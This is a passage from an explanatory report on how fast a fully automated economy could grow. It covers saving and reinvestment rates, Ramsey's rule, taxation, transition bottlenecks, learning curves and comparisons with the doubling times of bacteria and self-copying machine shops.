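The von Neumann rate assumes that nobody consumes anything. The owners of machines would consume part of the output, and how much they consume could affect growth more than the price of robots or the quality of copper ore.

### What countries invest now

Americans put 17.7 percent of GDP into private buildings, equipment, software and other fixed capital in 2025, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic product*. Most of this only replaced old capital. The bureau's *Shares of gross domestic income* puts private depreciation at 13.8 percent of income in 2024, which leaves about 4 percent of output to enlarge the private capital stock. Depreciation of private and public capital together rose from 10 percent of income in 1929 to 16.7 percent in 2023, according to the bureau.

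Some countries have invested far more. China has put over 40 percent of GDP into new capital in most years since the mid-2000s, and Japan and South Korea came close to 40 percent at their peaks. Governments steered bank lending toward industry, and companies kept much of their profits, so these rates were not simply what households preferred.

The table applies such rates to an automated economy. It uses Binder's maximum of 0.59 a year, which allows for mining costs, construction delays and realistic stops for maintenance. If half the capital is equipment that loses 15 percent of its value a year and half is structures that lose 3 percent, depreciation averages 9 percent. A dollar of capital then produces 68 cents of output a year before depreciation (0.59 + 0.09).

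| Share of output invested | Growth after wear | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 13 percent | about zero | none |
| 18 percent, as in the United States | 3 percent | 21 years |
| 42 percent, as in China | 20 percent | 3.5 years |
| 60 percent | 32 percent | 2.2 years |
| 100 percent | 59 percent | 1.2 years |

At American rates of investment, a fully automated economy would grow about as fast as the world economy does now. To pass the threshold for explosive growth, it would have to invest about 52 percent of its output, more than China ever has. If plants never stopped, the maximum growth rate would be 0.95 a year, and investing about a third of output would be enough to pass the threshold.

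Present habits may be a poor guide, however. Investors today expect to earn perhaps 5 or 10 percent a year, but in the automated economy they would earn 59 percent.

### The rule for optimal saving

Economists usually analyze this choice with a rule that the British mathematician Frank Ramsey published in 1928. Suppose someone can either consume a dollar now or invest it for a year at a return r. There are two reasons to consume it now. One is impatience, measured by ρ (rho), the rate at which people discount the future simply because it is later. The other is that people who expect to be richer next year will get less from an extra dollar then.

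The smoothing parameter η (eta) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people consume more. Doubling someone's consumption halves the value of another dollar to them if η is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if η is 2. People with a high η therefore prefer smooth consumption to consuming little now and much more later.

If consumption grows at a rate g, a dollar loses value at a rate of ρ + ηg while its owner waits. As long as r is higher than this, people gain by consuming less now and more later, which makes consumption grow faster. They stop when the two sides are equal:

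r = ρ + ηg, so g = (r − ρ)/η.

In an economy with AK growth, r is the maximum growth rate, and capital, output and consumption all grow at g. After replacing worn-out capital, the economy reinvests a share g/r of the remaining output. This share is close to 1/η if impatience is small compared with the return r.

Most estimates of η in *The AI Industrial Explosion* lie between 1 and 2. Binder cites a 2006 study in which Raj Chetty used data on how people's working hours respond to wages and found values above 2 hard to justify. In a survey of more than 200 economists by Moritz Drupp and colleagues, the most common answer was 1 and the average was 1.35. But the survey answers are judgments about how to set up a model, and the other estimates come from economies where consumption grows by a few percent a year.

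The next table applies the rule to a return of 59 percent.

| Smoothing parameter | Impatience per year | Share reinvested after wear | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 percent | 97 percent | 57 percent | 1.2 years |
| 1 | 10 percent | 83 percent | 49 percent | 1.4 years |
| 1.5 | 2 percent | 64 percent | 38 percent | 1.8 years |
| 1.5 | 10 percent | 55 percent | 33 percent | 2.1 years |
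| 2 | 2 percent | 48 percent | 29 percent | 2.4 years |
| 2 | 10 percent | 42 percent | 25 percent | 2.8 years |

Only the last row falls short of explosive growth, and only slightly, since a continuous rate of 25 percent compounds to 28 percent a year. An impatience of 10 percent is high by present standards, because it would imply a normal return of 13 percent with an η of 1.5 and consumption growing by 2 percent a year. Binder argues that impatience could still be large if rapid growth brought political instability or a risk of catastrophe, because people would care less about a future they might not live to see.

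The rule has not predicted people's saving well. Ramsey's own example called for saving about 60 percent of income, far more than people saved in his time or save now. The table therefore shows what patient, well-informed owners would choose, and actual owners might consume more.

### Two doubling times that seem to conflict

After accounting for consumption, Binder estimates growth of 0.32 a year (doubling about every 2.2 years) if plants run around the clock with realistic stops, and 0.57 (about every 1.2 years) if they never stop. Allowing for rounding, both growth rates are consistent with an η of 1.5 and an impatience of 10 percent. At today's operating hours, the same assumptions give 0.23 a year, or a doubling every three years, which is slightly too slow to count as explosive.

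In a later article, Binder wrote that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. This is faster than the 2.2-year doubling time, which assumes that people reinvest slightly more than half, because it implies a higher maximum growth rate. Reinvesting half of what remains after wear halves growth, so doubling in 20 months implies doubling in 10 with full reinvestment, or a maximum growth rate of about 0.83 a year. This is close to Binder's estimates before mining costs and construction delays. With those included, reinvesting half would double the economy in about 28 months.

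### Whether people would save less as returns rose

A higher return gives people a reason to save, because each dollar saved buys more later, but it also makes owners of capital richer, which gives them a reason to consume more now. If η is 1, these effects cancel, and with an impatience of 10 percent, owners consume a tenth of their wealth each year whatever it earns. If η is 2, raising the return from 20 to 60 percent raises their annual consumption from 15 to 35 percent of their wealth. Their wealth still grows faster, by 25 percent a year instead of 5, because the return rises by more than their consumption.

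Trammell and Korinek use this reasoning to argue that falling saving rates could not stop growth from accelerating. If technology keeps making machines more productive, the return on capital keeps rising. By Ramsey's rule, the growth rate of consumption must also rise, and consumption cannot keep accelerating unless output does.

The argument requires η to stay below some fixed limit as people get richer. In the example above, growth would stay at 5 percent if η rose from 2 to 10 while the return tripled. At an η of 10, doubling someone's consumption would make another dollar worth about a thousandth as much to them, so they would have very little reason to invest for a richer future. The assumption is hard to test because nobody has observed people hundreds of times as rich as today's average.

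A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* raised the same issue by asking who would buy a car every other day. Another commenter answered that arms races, or projects to remake the world to fit an ideology or religion, could absorb any amount of output. The first reader replied that these were special scenarios, not a normal continuation of economic growth. This seems fair, but reinvestment could continue without every owner having such a project. In an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Philip Trammell, Patel asked what would happen if some people or AI systems valued wealth for its own sake. Such owners would keep investing after others had everything they wanted, and would gradually come to own most of the capital.

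### Workers who save and retirees who spend

Ramsey's rule also treats everyone as a single investor who lives forever, or who cares about descendants as much as about themselves. If some people earn wages and others own the machines, automation can change total saving by moving income between the two groups.

Automation might raise saving, because it shifts income from workers to owners of capital. Trammell and Korinek cite work by Andrew Berg, Edward Buffie and Luis-Felipe Zanna, who emphasize that people living mainly on wages save a smaller share of their income than people living mainly on returns from capital.

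But in a family of models by Jeffrey Sachs, Laurence Kotlikoff, Seth Benzell and others, automation can reduce the saving that pays for it. These are overlapping-generations models, in which people work and save when young and live on their savings when old. Suppose workers earn 100 units and save 40, which they use to buy all the economy's machines from retirees. The retirees spend the proceeds and leave nothing to their children. If better machines push wages down to 60, the next generation, saving the same share of its wages, can save only 24. The capital stock shrinks, even though each machine earns more.

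Emanuel Gasteiger and Klaus Prettner found that automation cannot sustain long-run growth in the standard version of this model, because all investment comes from wages. The same technology does allow sustained growth if a single long-lived investor owns everything. They also found that a tax on robots could raise output per person but not start sustained growth.

Stagnation is a real possibility, but the model is poorly suited to a fast-growing economy. People in it usually live for two periods of about 30 years each, so they decide how much to save only once. An economy that doubled every 2.2 years would double nearly 14 times in one such period. Workers with retirement accounts would reinvest their dividends throughout those years, even if they planned to spend everything at the end. Companies also retain profits, and wealthy families leave bequests. The economy would stagnate only if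 nearly all the income from capital went to people who spent both that income and the capital itself.

*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) gets a milder result from a model of workers and retirees. Better AI raises the return on capital, while longer lives lower it by leading people to save more for retirement. In the main version, AI also raises wages, so workers still have income to save. Wages fall only if AI replaces labor much more easily than most estimates suggest. Yango considers that case empirically implausible, but it is the relevant one for full automation.

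### When machines can pay for more machines

In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) ask when automation can continue without workers' savings. Their model economy uses ordinary capital, human labor and "artificial labour", which does people's work but which investors can own and expand. People save a fixed share of each kind of income. "Breakaway" occurs when the savings from capital and artificial labor income are enough to replace everything that wears out and to automate further tasks at a required pace.

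The example below uses invented numbers. People save 30 percent of the income from capital and artificial labor, and 10 percent of wages.

| | Before | After more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 98 |
| Wages | 40 | 25 |
| Income from capital and artificial labor | 60 | 73 |
| Savings from that income | 18 | 21.9 |
| Cost of replacement and further automation | 20 | 20 |

At first, automation requires 2 units of savings from workers, who save 4. Afterward it requires none, even though output has fallen. Edhan and Hellman prove that this can happen because automation increases the relevant savings both by raising output and by shifting income from workers to the owners of machines, and the shift alone can be enough.

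Breakaway may not last. In the main case, it persists only if each further step of automation adds at least as much to non-labor savings as to the cost of continuing. That cost can rise steeply when few tasks are left to automate, because halving the number left doubles the cost of automating at the same pace. The cost need not rise if the required pace of automation falls quickly enough.

Before breakaway, rapid automation can lower wages and so reduce the savings that fund it. Whether wages fall depends on how easily artificial labor replaces human labor. If ordinary capital earns a third of income, adding artificial labor lowers total wages when the elasticity of substitution between artificial and human labor is above 3, and raises them when it is below 3. Savings from capital and artificial labor rise in both cases. If total wages collapse near full automation, workers' savings disappear,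 even if the few remaining jobs pay well.

The paper contains no estimates for a real economy, and it assumes fixed saving rates, which Ramsey's rule tries to determine. Its conditions still help compare the other models. In the two-period model, retirees save nothing from their capital income, so breakaway never happens. At the other extreme, if machines already do every task, breakaway requires only that investment cover depreciation. In this section's first table, covering depreciation takes 13 percent of output, while explosive growth takes 52 percent. An economy could therefore finance its own automation for decades without growing explosively.

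### Competition between companies and countries

Binder expects companies and countries to reinvest most of their output because those that don't would fall behind. Suppose two countries start out equal and could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first produces twice as much as the second after two years.

The argument is weaker for companies than it looks, because a company that may have to build new factories to compete can raise the money from outside investors, and its owners can still spend their dividends. Competition affects which companies expand, but total investment depends on how much all owners together decide to save.

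Over time, though, differences in how much owners reinvest would raise the average reinvestment rate. Suppose that a tenth of the capital belongs to people who reinvest all their income after wear, and the rest to people who reinvest 40 percent. At a return of 59 percent, the first group would own half the capital after about six years, and the growth rate would have risen from 27 to 41 percent. A few heavy savers could therefore set the long-run growth rate, provided nobody taxed away their gains.

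Rivalry between states is a stronger motive, because a country cannot secure itself against a rival whose economy has outgrown its own. But military competition also uses up output, since tanks and drones don't build factories. A government that expects a war soon would divert machines from making more machines to making weapons. Arms races would favor reinvestment most if governments felt threatened in the long run but safe for the next few years.

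### Taxes and political choice

Governments could also decide to slow growth. If they tax the return on capital and give the money to people who spend it, owners have less reason to save and less income to save from. The table uses a return of 59 percent, an impatience of 10 percent and an η of 1.5. It assumes owners follow Ramsey's rule and cannot avoid the tax.

| Tax on returns after wear | Growth | Doubling time |
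|---|---|---|
| None | 33 percent | 2.1 years |
| 25 percent | 23 percent | 3.0 years |
| 50 percent | 13 percent | 5.3 years |
| 75 percent | 3 percent | 22 years |

On these assumptions, a 25 percent tax would keep growth just below the explosive threshold. The tax would slow growth permanently, whereas in Solow's model lower saving slows growth only for a while. Steigum (2011), in *Robotics and Growth*, found that subsidizing saving can permanently raise the growth rate if robots replace workers easily enough. Mistlbacher (2022), in *Robotics and growth with electricity and taxation*, extended Steigum's model and found that taxes on robots lower growth and interest rates while raising wages. A tax on electricity works the same way if robots use more power than other capital, but in a numerical example its long-term effect was much smaller.

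How governments used the money would matter as much as the tax rate. A state that invested its revenue in more factories could keep growth high while owning a growing part of the economy. Payments that guaranteed everyone a fixed standard of living would soon take only a small share of output. If they took 80 percent at first, they would take 8 percent once the economy was ten times as large. But payments set at a fixed share of output would slow growth for as long as they lasted.

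In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder simulated an economy that held consumption at today's level. The share of output invested passed 60 percent by the second year and approached 90 percent by the fourth. Nobody became poorer, because the extra investment came entirely from additional output. Binder adds that no real economy would hold consumption down for that long.

People would have good reasons to demand more. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take over ten times today's physical output. If the economy doubled every 2.2 years, it would need a little more than seven years to grow that much, and voters might not agree to wait.

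Binder doubts that any government could hold back growth for long, because investors could build automated factories almost anywhere and a country that refused them would lose the profits to its neighbors. The same threat would limit taxes on capital. If governments agreed on a common tax, investors could not escape it by moving, but the faster an untaxed economy could grow, the more each government would be tempted to cheat.

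Voters may also lose influence. Governments have needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and Binder warns that full automation could end this dependence, as oil revenue has done in some countries. Rulers who no longer needed public support could reinvest nearly everything or spend lavishly on themselves. Binder sees no good reason to trust any particular model of saving in an economy changing this fast.

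## How the pace would change: a slow start, then better methods

An economy can grow at its von Neumann rate only if it already has the right mix of industries, and today's economies don't. Machinery makes up about 1 percent of American output but 17 percent of Binder's fastest-growing mix. Most existing capacity, such as hospitals and shopping malls, can't help close that gap because it can't be used to make machine tools.

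Growth would therefore start slowly even if AI could do every job tomorrow. It could later outpace Binder's yearly doubling, first as owners dropped production methods designed around human workers and then as new technology arrived.

### The first few years

Binder begins with a rough calculation. Investors put a fixed share of GDP into a new, fully automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes. If the sector can grow at a rate g, s is the share of GDP that investors put in, and capital is worth k years of output, the new sector matches the old economy after

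t = ln(1 + gk/s) / g years.

Suppose g is 0.6 and k is 3. If s is 13 percent, roughly what Americans now spend on physical capital, the new sector catches up in 4.5 years. If s is only 0.1 percent, it takes 12.5 years. Cutting investment by a factor of 130 delays the catch-up by just eight years, because 130-fold growth takes about seven doublings. Reluctant investors could therefore delay fast growth much more easily than they could prevent it.

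This formula assumes that investors can buy the right equipment from the start. Binder's fuller model drops that assumption. It divides the American economy into 71 industries, and no industry can produce more than its installed capital allows. An imaginary planner decides how much new capacity to build in each industry, while people consume exactly what they consume now.

According to the turnpike theorem, the planner's ultimate goal hardly matters. Whether the planner wants electricity or shoes, the quickest way to get a lot of either is to build up the fastest-growing mix first, then switch to the desired product near the end. Drivers on a long trip similarly go out of their way to reach a highway.

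In the model, output of machinery and metals doubles within months because so little of the economy makes them now. Electricity and other utilities grow the slowest of the essential industries because they are already large and power plants need a lot of capital. Since every industry uses energy, Binder treats utilities as the best single measure of the economy's size.

| Output of utilities compared with today | Today's operating hours | Plants running around the clock |
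|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 times | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 8 times | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

Even in the faster case, energy output cannot double within two years, and these figures leave out construction delays. With a half-year delay, half of output invested and operation around the clock, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3, which Binder rounds to four and two. If people invest 30 percent of output and the delay is a year, the first doubling takes 6.7 years. Investing more than about 70 percent makes almost no difference, because the industries that make capital goods can't expand any faster.

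Scrapping buildings and equipment that the growing economy doesn't need would save a few months at most, because people still use most of them and houses are of little use for building factories.

The early stage might look like an ordinary investment boom. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so the prices of physical goods would rise before they fell, and factories might even hire more people for a while.

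The model probably makes the first year or two look too easy. It treats all machinery makers as one industry, so a plant that now makes air conditioners can switch to machine tools immediately. Its planner also never misjudges demand, and it starts when machines can already do every job. In an interview with Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB 2026), Jones suggested that good robots might take several years to develop, perhaps a decade, even with AI helping to design them. Companies could make some of the adjustment during those years by building robot factories and power plants, which would shorten the transition once full automation arrived.

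### Wartime America and China's power plants

The United States changed its mix of industries about as drastically in the Second World War. Annual aircraft production rose sixteenfold, from some 6,000 in 1940 to 96,000 in 1944. Over the same period, total output rose by about three-quarters and electricity generation by a little over half. As in Binder's model, the favored industries grew much faster than the power supply.

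The comparison is imperfect. The war economy could expand more easily because it could draw on millions of unemployed people. But much of its extra output was weapons, which cannot produce anything, whereas Binder's planner uses every spare ton of steel to build more capacity.

China is a closer match for electricity. It doubled its generation between 2002 and 2007 with human workers, while investing around 40 percent of GDP. A first doubling in four years would be only slightly faster than that. The second doubling, in about two years, would be much faster than China's and, unlike the first, would depend on machine workers multiplying along with the power plants.

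### Methods designed around people

Binder's estimate of yearly doubling assumes factories keep their 2017 methods. In a follow-up, Binder estimated how much faster the economy could grow if factories changed those methods without inventing anything.

The simplest change is to stop paying for things a company needs only because it employs people. A mining company buys lunches, rents offices and runs a payroll department. Its trucks have cabs, and its plants have locker rooms and parking. Offices account for the largest savings.

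A second change is to run every plant more like the best ones. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile gets roughly 50 percent more output from the same inputs than the average plant. Binder attributes only about a third of the differences between plants to things AI could fix, such as poor management. He also assumes that half of the resulting gain would save labor, which would already be cheap by then. That leaves a saving of around 6 percent on equipment and materials, so this change adds little.

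The third is to build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. Suppose a sturdy machine sells for $100 and loses 5 percent of its value a year, while a flimsy one that does the same work sells for $60 and loses 20 percent. At an interest rate of 5 percent, the sturdy machine costs $10 a year and the flimsy one $15. At 80 percent, the sturdy machine costs $85 a year and the flimsy one $60. Ironmakers faced a similar choice in the 19th century, when Chicago's blast furnaces wore out their linings much faster than English ones. Potter, of the South Chicago Works, calculated that an American furnace would make nearly 30 percent more iron over the same period, even after two relinings, at an extra cost of ten cents a ton.

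Finally, factories could use more labor and less equipment. Binder puts the cost of a machine worker at about 8 percent of a human wage, so a steel mill with fifty machine workers and simple equipment could be a better investment than one with five workers and elaborate equipment. Binder estimates this effect in two ways. One uses the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital. The other allows production to switch among methods that American industries used in 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017, for 97 goods similar enough to compare across the years.

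Binder's results in the table assume that plants run around the clock, construction is as fast as anyone has achieved, permits cause no delays, and nobody consumes anything. The rates are continuously compounded.

| Production methods | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Shorter-lived equipment only | just under 0.85 | 10 months |
| No offices or services for human workers | 0.88 | 9 months |
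| All four changes, using the elasticity | 1.28 to 1.41 | 6 to 6.5 months |
| No offices or services, plus older methods for the most comparable goods | 1.12 | 7 months |
| Older methods for all 97 goods, plus the first three changes | 1.69 to 1.84 | 4.5 to 5 months |

Binder estimates an overall rate of between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. Consumption would slow this to a doubling every 7 to 14 months, assuming a smoothing parameter of 1.5 and an impatience of 10 percent. Binder did not recalculate how quickly such an economy would use up cheap ores and fuels.

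Binder trusts the estimate for removing offices and services most, and it requires little more than accounting data. The estimates for short-lived equipment are much weaker. The AI model Claude guessed how much cheaper engineers could make each kind of equipment, and no measurements support the guesses. Some limits are obvious, since a foundation has to carry its load and a power cable has to carry its current. The elasticity is also uncertain because economists measured it from small changes in wages, whereas here the cost of labor falls by more than 90 percent.

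Older methods avoid that problem, since real factories used them. But the factories of the late 1940s may look more efficient than they were. In constant prices, American manufacturers had about a third less fixed capital per unit of output in 1948 than in 1929, partly because shortages had kept them from expanding and they were running their plants unusually hard. Binder applies the 2017 allowance for longer hours to every year. If plants were busier in 1947 than in 2017, part of their apparent advantage came from long hours, and the calculation counts the gain from those hours twice.

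### Why delays matter more as growth speeds up

New factories come from past output, which was much smaller than today's if the economy is growing fast. The table applies the earlier formula for construction delays to a half-year delay.

| Growth without delay | Growth with a half-year delay | Share of growth lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 18 percent |
| 1 | 0.70 | 30 percent |
| 2 | 1.13 | 43 percent |
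| 4 | 1.71 | 57 percent |

Each doubling of productive capacity therefore raises growth by a smaller percentage than the one before. When growth is fast, shortening the delay raises it more than making equipment cheaper does.

Binder assumes that AI would eliminate the time spent on permits and cut many physical steps to about a third of their present length. Some physical steps are hard to shorten. Concrete has to harden, furnace linings have to cure, and a silicon wafer now spends about 90 days in an advanced chip factory.

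Binder deliberately leaves out waiting lists. For a power transformer, Binder counts only the three months it takes to make one, even though buyers may wait years. That is right for an economy with enough transformer factories. But in the first years of the transition there would be too few, and the waiting list would be the delay that mattered.

### Three stages and the learning curve

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, which Davidson and Hadshar presented as a rough research note, divides the process into three stages according to the technology each needs. In the first, AI systems direct human workers. In the second, robots do the physical work and build more robots. In the third, very small machines build almost anything, and their number might double in days or weeks.

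The first stage needs better AI but not better robots. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that AI could advise them moment by moment. Forethought estimates that workers would become twice as productive, firms would become three times as productive, and the number of manual workers would double as people lost their office jobs. Multiplying these gives a gain of about tenfold.

Forethought's tenfold estimate looks high. Having twice as many workers, each working twice as well, would quadruple labor, but the Cobb-Douglas function in the first section gives only 2.5 times the output if the amount of equipment stays the same. The threefold gain from better-run firms is also far larger than what Binder allows for closing the gap between plants. And a tenfold rise in physical output would need much more energy, which takes nearly five years to grow eightfold even in Binder's fastest case.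 A reader of the note argued instead that AI direction could achieve more than Forethought assumes, because the best workers may be many times better than the average.

The second stage can speed up as producers gain experience. In many industries, costs fall by a fairly constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles, a pattern called a learning curve. Forethought collected estimates of how many doublings it takes to halve costs.

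| Industry | Doublings needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Computer chips | 0.2 |
| Robots | 1 |
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 |
| Energy | 2 to 10 |

The figure for robots comes from the investment company ARK Invest, which did not publish its data. The figures for chips and the whole economy come from Bloom and colleagues and measure cumulative research spending instead of production. From this mix of figures, Forethought concludes that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

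The width of that range matters a lot. Suppose the first doubling takes a year. Without any learning, ten doublings, a thousandfold increase, would take ten years. If learning shortened each successive doubling by a constant factor, the ten would take 5.8 years if growth doubled in speed after every five doublings, 4.4 years if it did so after every three, and two years if it did so after every one.

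But cheaper robots alone would not have this effect, because robots are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs. Growth doubles only if buildings, steel mills and power plants also cost half as much to build, and even then construction delays reduce the gain. The slower learning curves are therefore the better guide, and the true figure could be worse than five doublings.

### What readers disputed

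One reader thought the learning curves too pessimistic because they describe how people learn. A superintelligent AI might learn more from each robot it built, so costs would fall further with each doubling of the number built. The counterargument was that greater intelligence gives a one-time gain. If AI learned ten times as much from each robot, it would reach a given cost after a tenth as many robots, but the curve's slope would stay the same. The reader replied that modern engineers can build a safe rope bridge on the first attempt, while earlier builders might have needed a thousand failures. The reader took this to mean that better methods of learning can change the slope too, though nobody has data that would settle the question.

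Another reader objected that mines take too long to open. Exploration and feasibility studies often last more than a decade, followed by 1.8 years of planning and permits and 2.6 years of construction. The reply, similar to Binder's answer about chip factories, was that companies can build many mines at once. That works only after somebody has found the deposits and started building years ahead. Long lead times are therefore another reason to expect a slow start rather than a permanently slow economy.

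A third objection from the reader was that a solar-powered factory could not copy itself in less than a year, because a solar panel takes one to four years to produce as much energy as its manufacture used. The limit is somewhat looser, because a panel can start contributing energy to new panels immediately. With continuous reinvestment, the number of panels would double in about eight months if the payback time were one year, and in 2.8 years if it were four. Both figures assume that all the energy goes into making panels and none into factories, robots or storage.

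With present-day panels, an economy that ran only on sunlight therefore couldn't double every four months, however capable its factories were. Doubling that fast without fossil fuels would require nuclear plants that can be built quickly or new technology for making panels with far less energy.

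## Comparisons with living things and designs for self-copying machines

Wolffia, a floating duckweed the size of a pinhead, lives on sunlight and can double in as little as a day, according to SciTechDaily. A reader of Forethought's note on the industrial explosion used duckweed to argue that the long energy payback time of solar panels is due to present technology, not physics.

Organisms are physical systems that build copies of themselves from the matter around them, so their doubling times show speeds that physics allows for self-copying machines in general. Many of these doubling times are far shorter than the year or so that Binder estimates for an automated economy. Whether factories could ever match them depends on what makes organisms fast.

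### How quickly organisms and robots double

Bacteria have the shortest recorded doubling times. Nahas, in *Breaking the Speed Limit on Cell Division*, gives about six minutes for *Clostridium perfringens*, which causes gut infections, and 9.4 minutes for *Vibrio natriegens*, which lives in salt marshes. Williams, in *Historical Perspectives on the Bacterium Vibrio natriegens*, gives 9.8 minutes for *V. natriegens* and considers it the fastest-growing organism known. Bacteria that make their own food are slower but still quick. *Unlocking the Constraints of Cyanobacterial Productivity* (2016) reports a doubling time of about 2.5 hours for one that lives by photosynthesis.

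| Population | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| *Clostridium perfringens* | about 6 minutes | Nahas |
| *Vibrio natriegens* | 9 to 10 minutes | Nahas, Williams |
| *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium | 20 minutes | Nahas |
| Photosynthetic bacterium | about 2.5 hours | *Unlocking the Constraints of Cyanobacterial Productivity* |
| Duckweed | as little as 1 day | SciTechDaily |
| Fruit flies | about 1 day | Forethought |
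| Rats | about 6 weeks | Forethought |
| The world's robots, latest doubling | 6 years | Forethought |
| People, at the peak growth rate of 2 percent a year | about 35 years | Kremer |

The fruit fly figure is a calculation. At 29°C a fly grows from egg to adult in a week, and a female can then lay up to 100 eggs a day. The population would double about once a day if every egg survived, and about every two days if only a tenth did.

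All the figures for plants, animals and bacteria assume ideal conditions, which never last. An *E. coli* cell weighs about a trillionth of a gram, but if it and its descendants kept doubling every 20 minutes, they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days. The robot figure shows how fast demand has grown and is little guide to how fast robots could copy themselves, because people build the robots and companies buy only as many as they can use.

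### What limits a bacterium

Ribosomes are large molecular complexes that build all of a cell's proteins, including the 50 or so in each ribosome. Klumpp explains in *Speed Limit for Cell Growth* that this limits how fast a cell can grow, because a ribosome needs time to make a full set of proteins for another ribosome. In *E. coli*, the set contains about 7,500 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. A ribosome adds about 15 of them a second, so making the set takes a little over eight minutes.

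If ribosomes made nothing but ribosomes, and every new one started work immediately, their number would grow by 12 percent a minute and double in just under six minutes. But ribosomes must also make the cell's other proteins. If 30 percent of their work goes into new ribosomes, growth falls to 3.6 percent a minute and the doubling time rises to 19 minutes, close to the real figure for *E. coli*.

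This is the AK formula again, without depreciation. The number of ribosomes that one ribosome could make in a minute corresponds to A, and the share of work that goes into new ribosomes corresponds to the reinvestment rate. Machine tools have a similar role in an economy. They can make parts for more machine tools, but they also have to make parts for trucks, pumps and turbines, so they multiply more slowly. An economy that starts with too few machine tools has to build more of them before it can build much else. Similarly, an *E. coli* with a single ribosome would need more than two years to make a cell's worth of protein. A real cell takes 20 minutes because it has between 10,000 and 100,000 ribosomes.

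Ribosomes also contain RNA, which makes up about two-thirds of their mass. Another molecular machine, RNA polymerase, makes the RNA, and ribosomes make the polymerases, so each depends on the other, like the machine and materials industries in the earlier example. Klumpp reports that Sarah Kostinski and Shlomi Reuveni calculated that *E. coli* would grow fastest with ribosomes of about two parts RNA to one part protein, which is the ratio bacteria have.

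Slow steps need not limit growth if they can overlap. *E. coli* takes 40 minutes to copy its DNA but divides every 20 minutes, because it starts new copies before it has finished the old ones. Binder's answer to the long construction times of chip factories was similarly to have enough of them under construction at once.

### Why small things copy faster

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) compared the masses and copying times of 126 species and nine artificial systems, most of which existed only as proposals. Copying time rose roughly with the fourth root of mass, so an organism 10,000 times as heavy takes about ten times as long to copy itself. One theory is that this results from the branching networks, such as blood vessels, that carry energy and materials through a body.

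This trend is a poor guide to whole economies. It would imply a copying time of about 100 years for a million tons of equipment, whereas Binder's estimate is about one year for far more equipment. An economy can copy itself faster than the trend implies because thousands of mines and factories work side by side, and their supplies don't all have to pass through one body.

Machines benefit more from being small. If a cutting tool moves at the same speed whatever its size, a lathe one-fifth as long finishes each cut in a fifth of the time. The lathe and the parts it makes both weigh 1/125 as much, so it produces its own weight in parts five times as fast.

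Carl Feynman, the engineer who commented on Binder's series, applied this rule to a miniature machine shop in *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* (2024). He started from the same figure of about a year for copying an ordinary shop, which he based on machine tool prices. Tools one-fifth the usual size would cut this to a fifth, and working around the clock would cut it to a quarter of that. He then doubled the result because robots are clumsier than people, which gives a tenth of a year, or about five weeks.

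The shop would fit in a metal shed a meter across and weigh about 50 kilograms. It could also build a somewhat larger shop, which could build an even larger one, so the quickest way to get many full-sized factories would be to make many copies of the smallest shop and build larger ones only at the end.

The estimate depends on the starting figure of one year for copying an ordinary shop, which Feynman checked only by asking one professional machinist. If copying an ordinary shop took five years, the miniature one would need six months. Some equipment also works poorly when it is small. A small furnace loses heat quickly because it has a lot of surface for its volume, which is also why a bacterium absorbs food quickly. Feynman guessed that a steel mill would have to melt at least a cubic meter at a time, so he proposed one large mill for every 15,000 shops.

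In the discussion of Feynman's design, a reader with manufacturing experience replied that it is still hard to remove people from machine shops. The reader's former employer had been trying for more than a decade to fully automate production. Its machines often ran for six hours or more without attention, but some needed frequent help. Feynman's design relies on AI to deal with such problems.

### Whether heat limits the speed of copying

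Copying uses energy, and some of it has to become heat. England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, tried to calculate the minimum. The second law of thermodynamics implies that a process must produce more entropy, roughly disorder, the less likely it is to run backward. A new bacterium almost never turns back into the food it came from, so making one must release a good deal of heat. For a simple replicator, the rule is

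entropy produced per copy ≥ ln(copying rate / reversal rate).

England estimated that *E. coli* releases less than three times the minimum heat. He also applied the rule to an RNA molecule that copies itself in an hour. The copying reaction releases about 10 kilocalories per mole, more than the required 7. DNA is far more durable, which raises the minimum to 16, so the same reaction could not copy DNA at that speed.

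Even if the rule is right, it hardly restricts how fast bacteria can grow, because the minimum heat they must release rises only with the logarithm of their growth rate. By England's formula, if *E. coli* divided twice as fast, the minimum heat released per division would rise by less than 2 percent.

*Biology and nonequilibrium* (2015) rederived the underlying relation from different assumptions. But Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, argues that the relation doesn't connect heat to growth as people usually assume. The reversal rate is the rate at which organisms turn back into exactly the ingredients that made them. If every organism had a fixed chance of copying itself and a fixed chance of reversing, the entropy required per copy would rise without limit as the population grew, which is impossible. Real organisms instead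 break down into other waste products, a process separate from copying, so no general law relates the heat of copying to the rates of growth and death.

Chemistry may set a stricter limit. Mehta and Kondev (2025), in *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?*, estimated the shortest possible doubling time of a cell from how quickly molecules can meet and react. The result depends heavily on the energy barrier each reaction has to cross. It is about 10 seconds for a barrier of 0.4 electronvolts, eight minutes for 0.5, and thousands of years for 1. The fastest recorded doubling times fall within this range, but the range is too wide to show whether bacteria could double much faster. Even a precise estimate would not limit a machine shop, because a lathe doesn't depend on these reactions.

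### Machines designed to copy themselves

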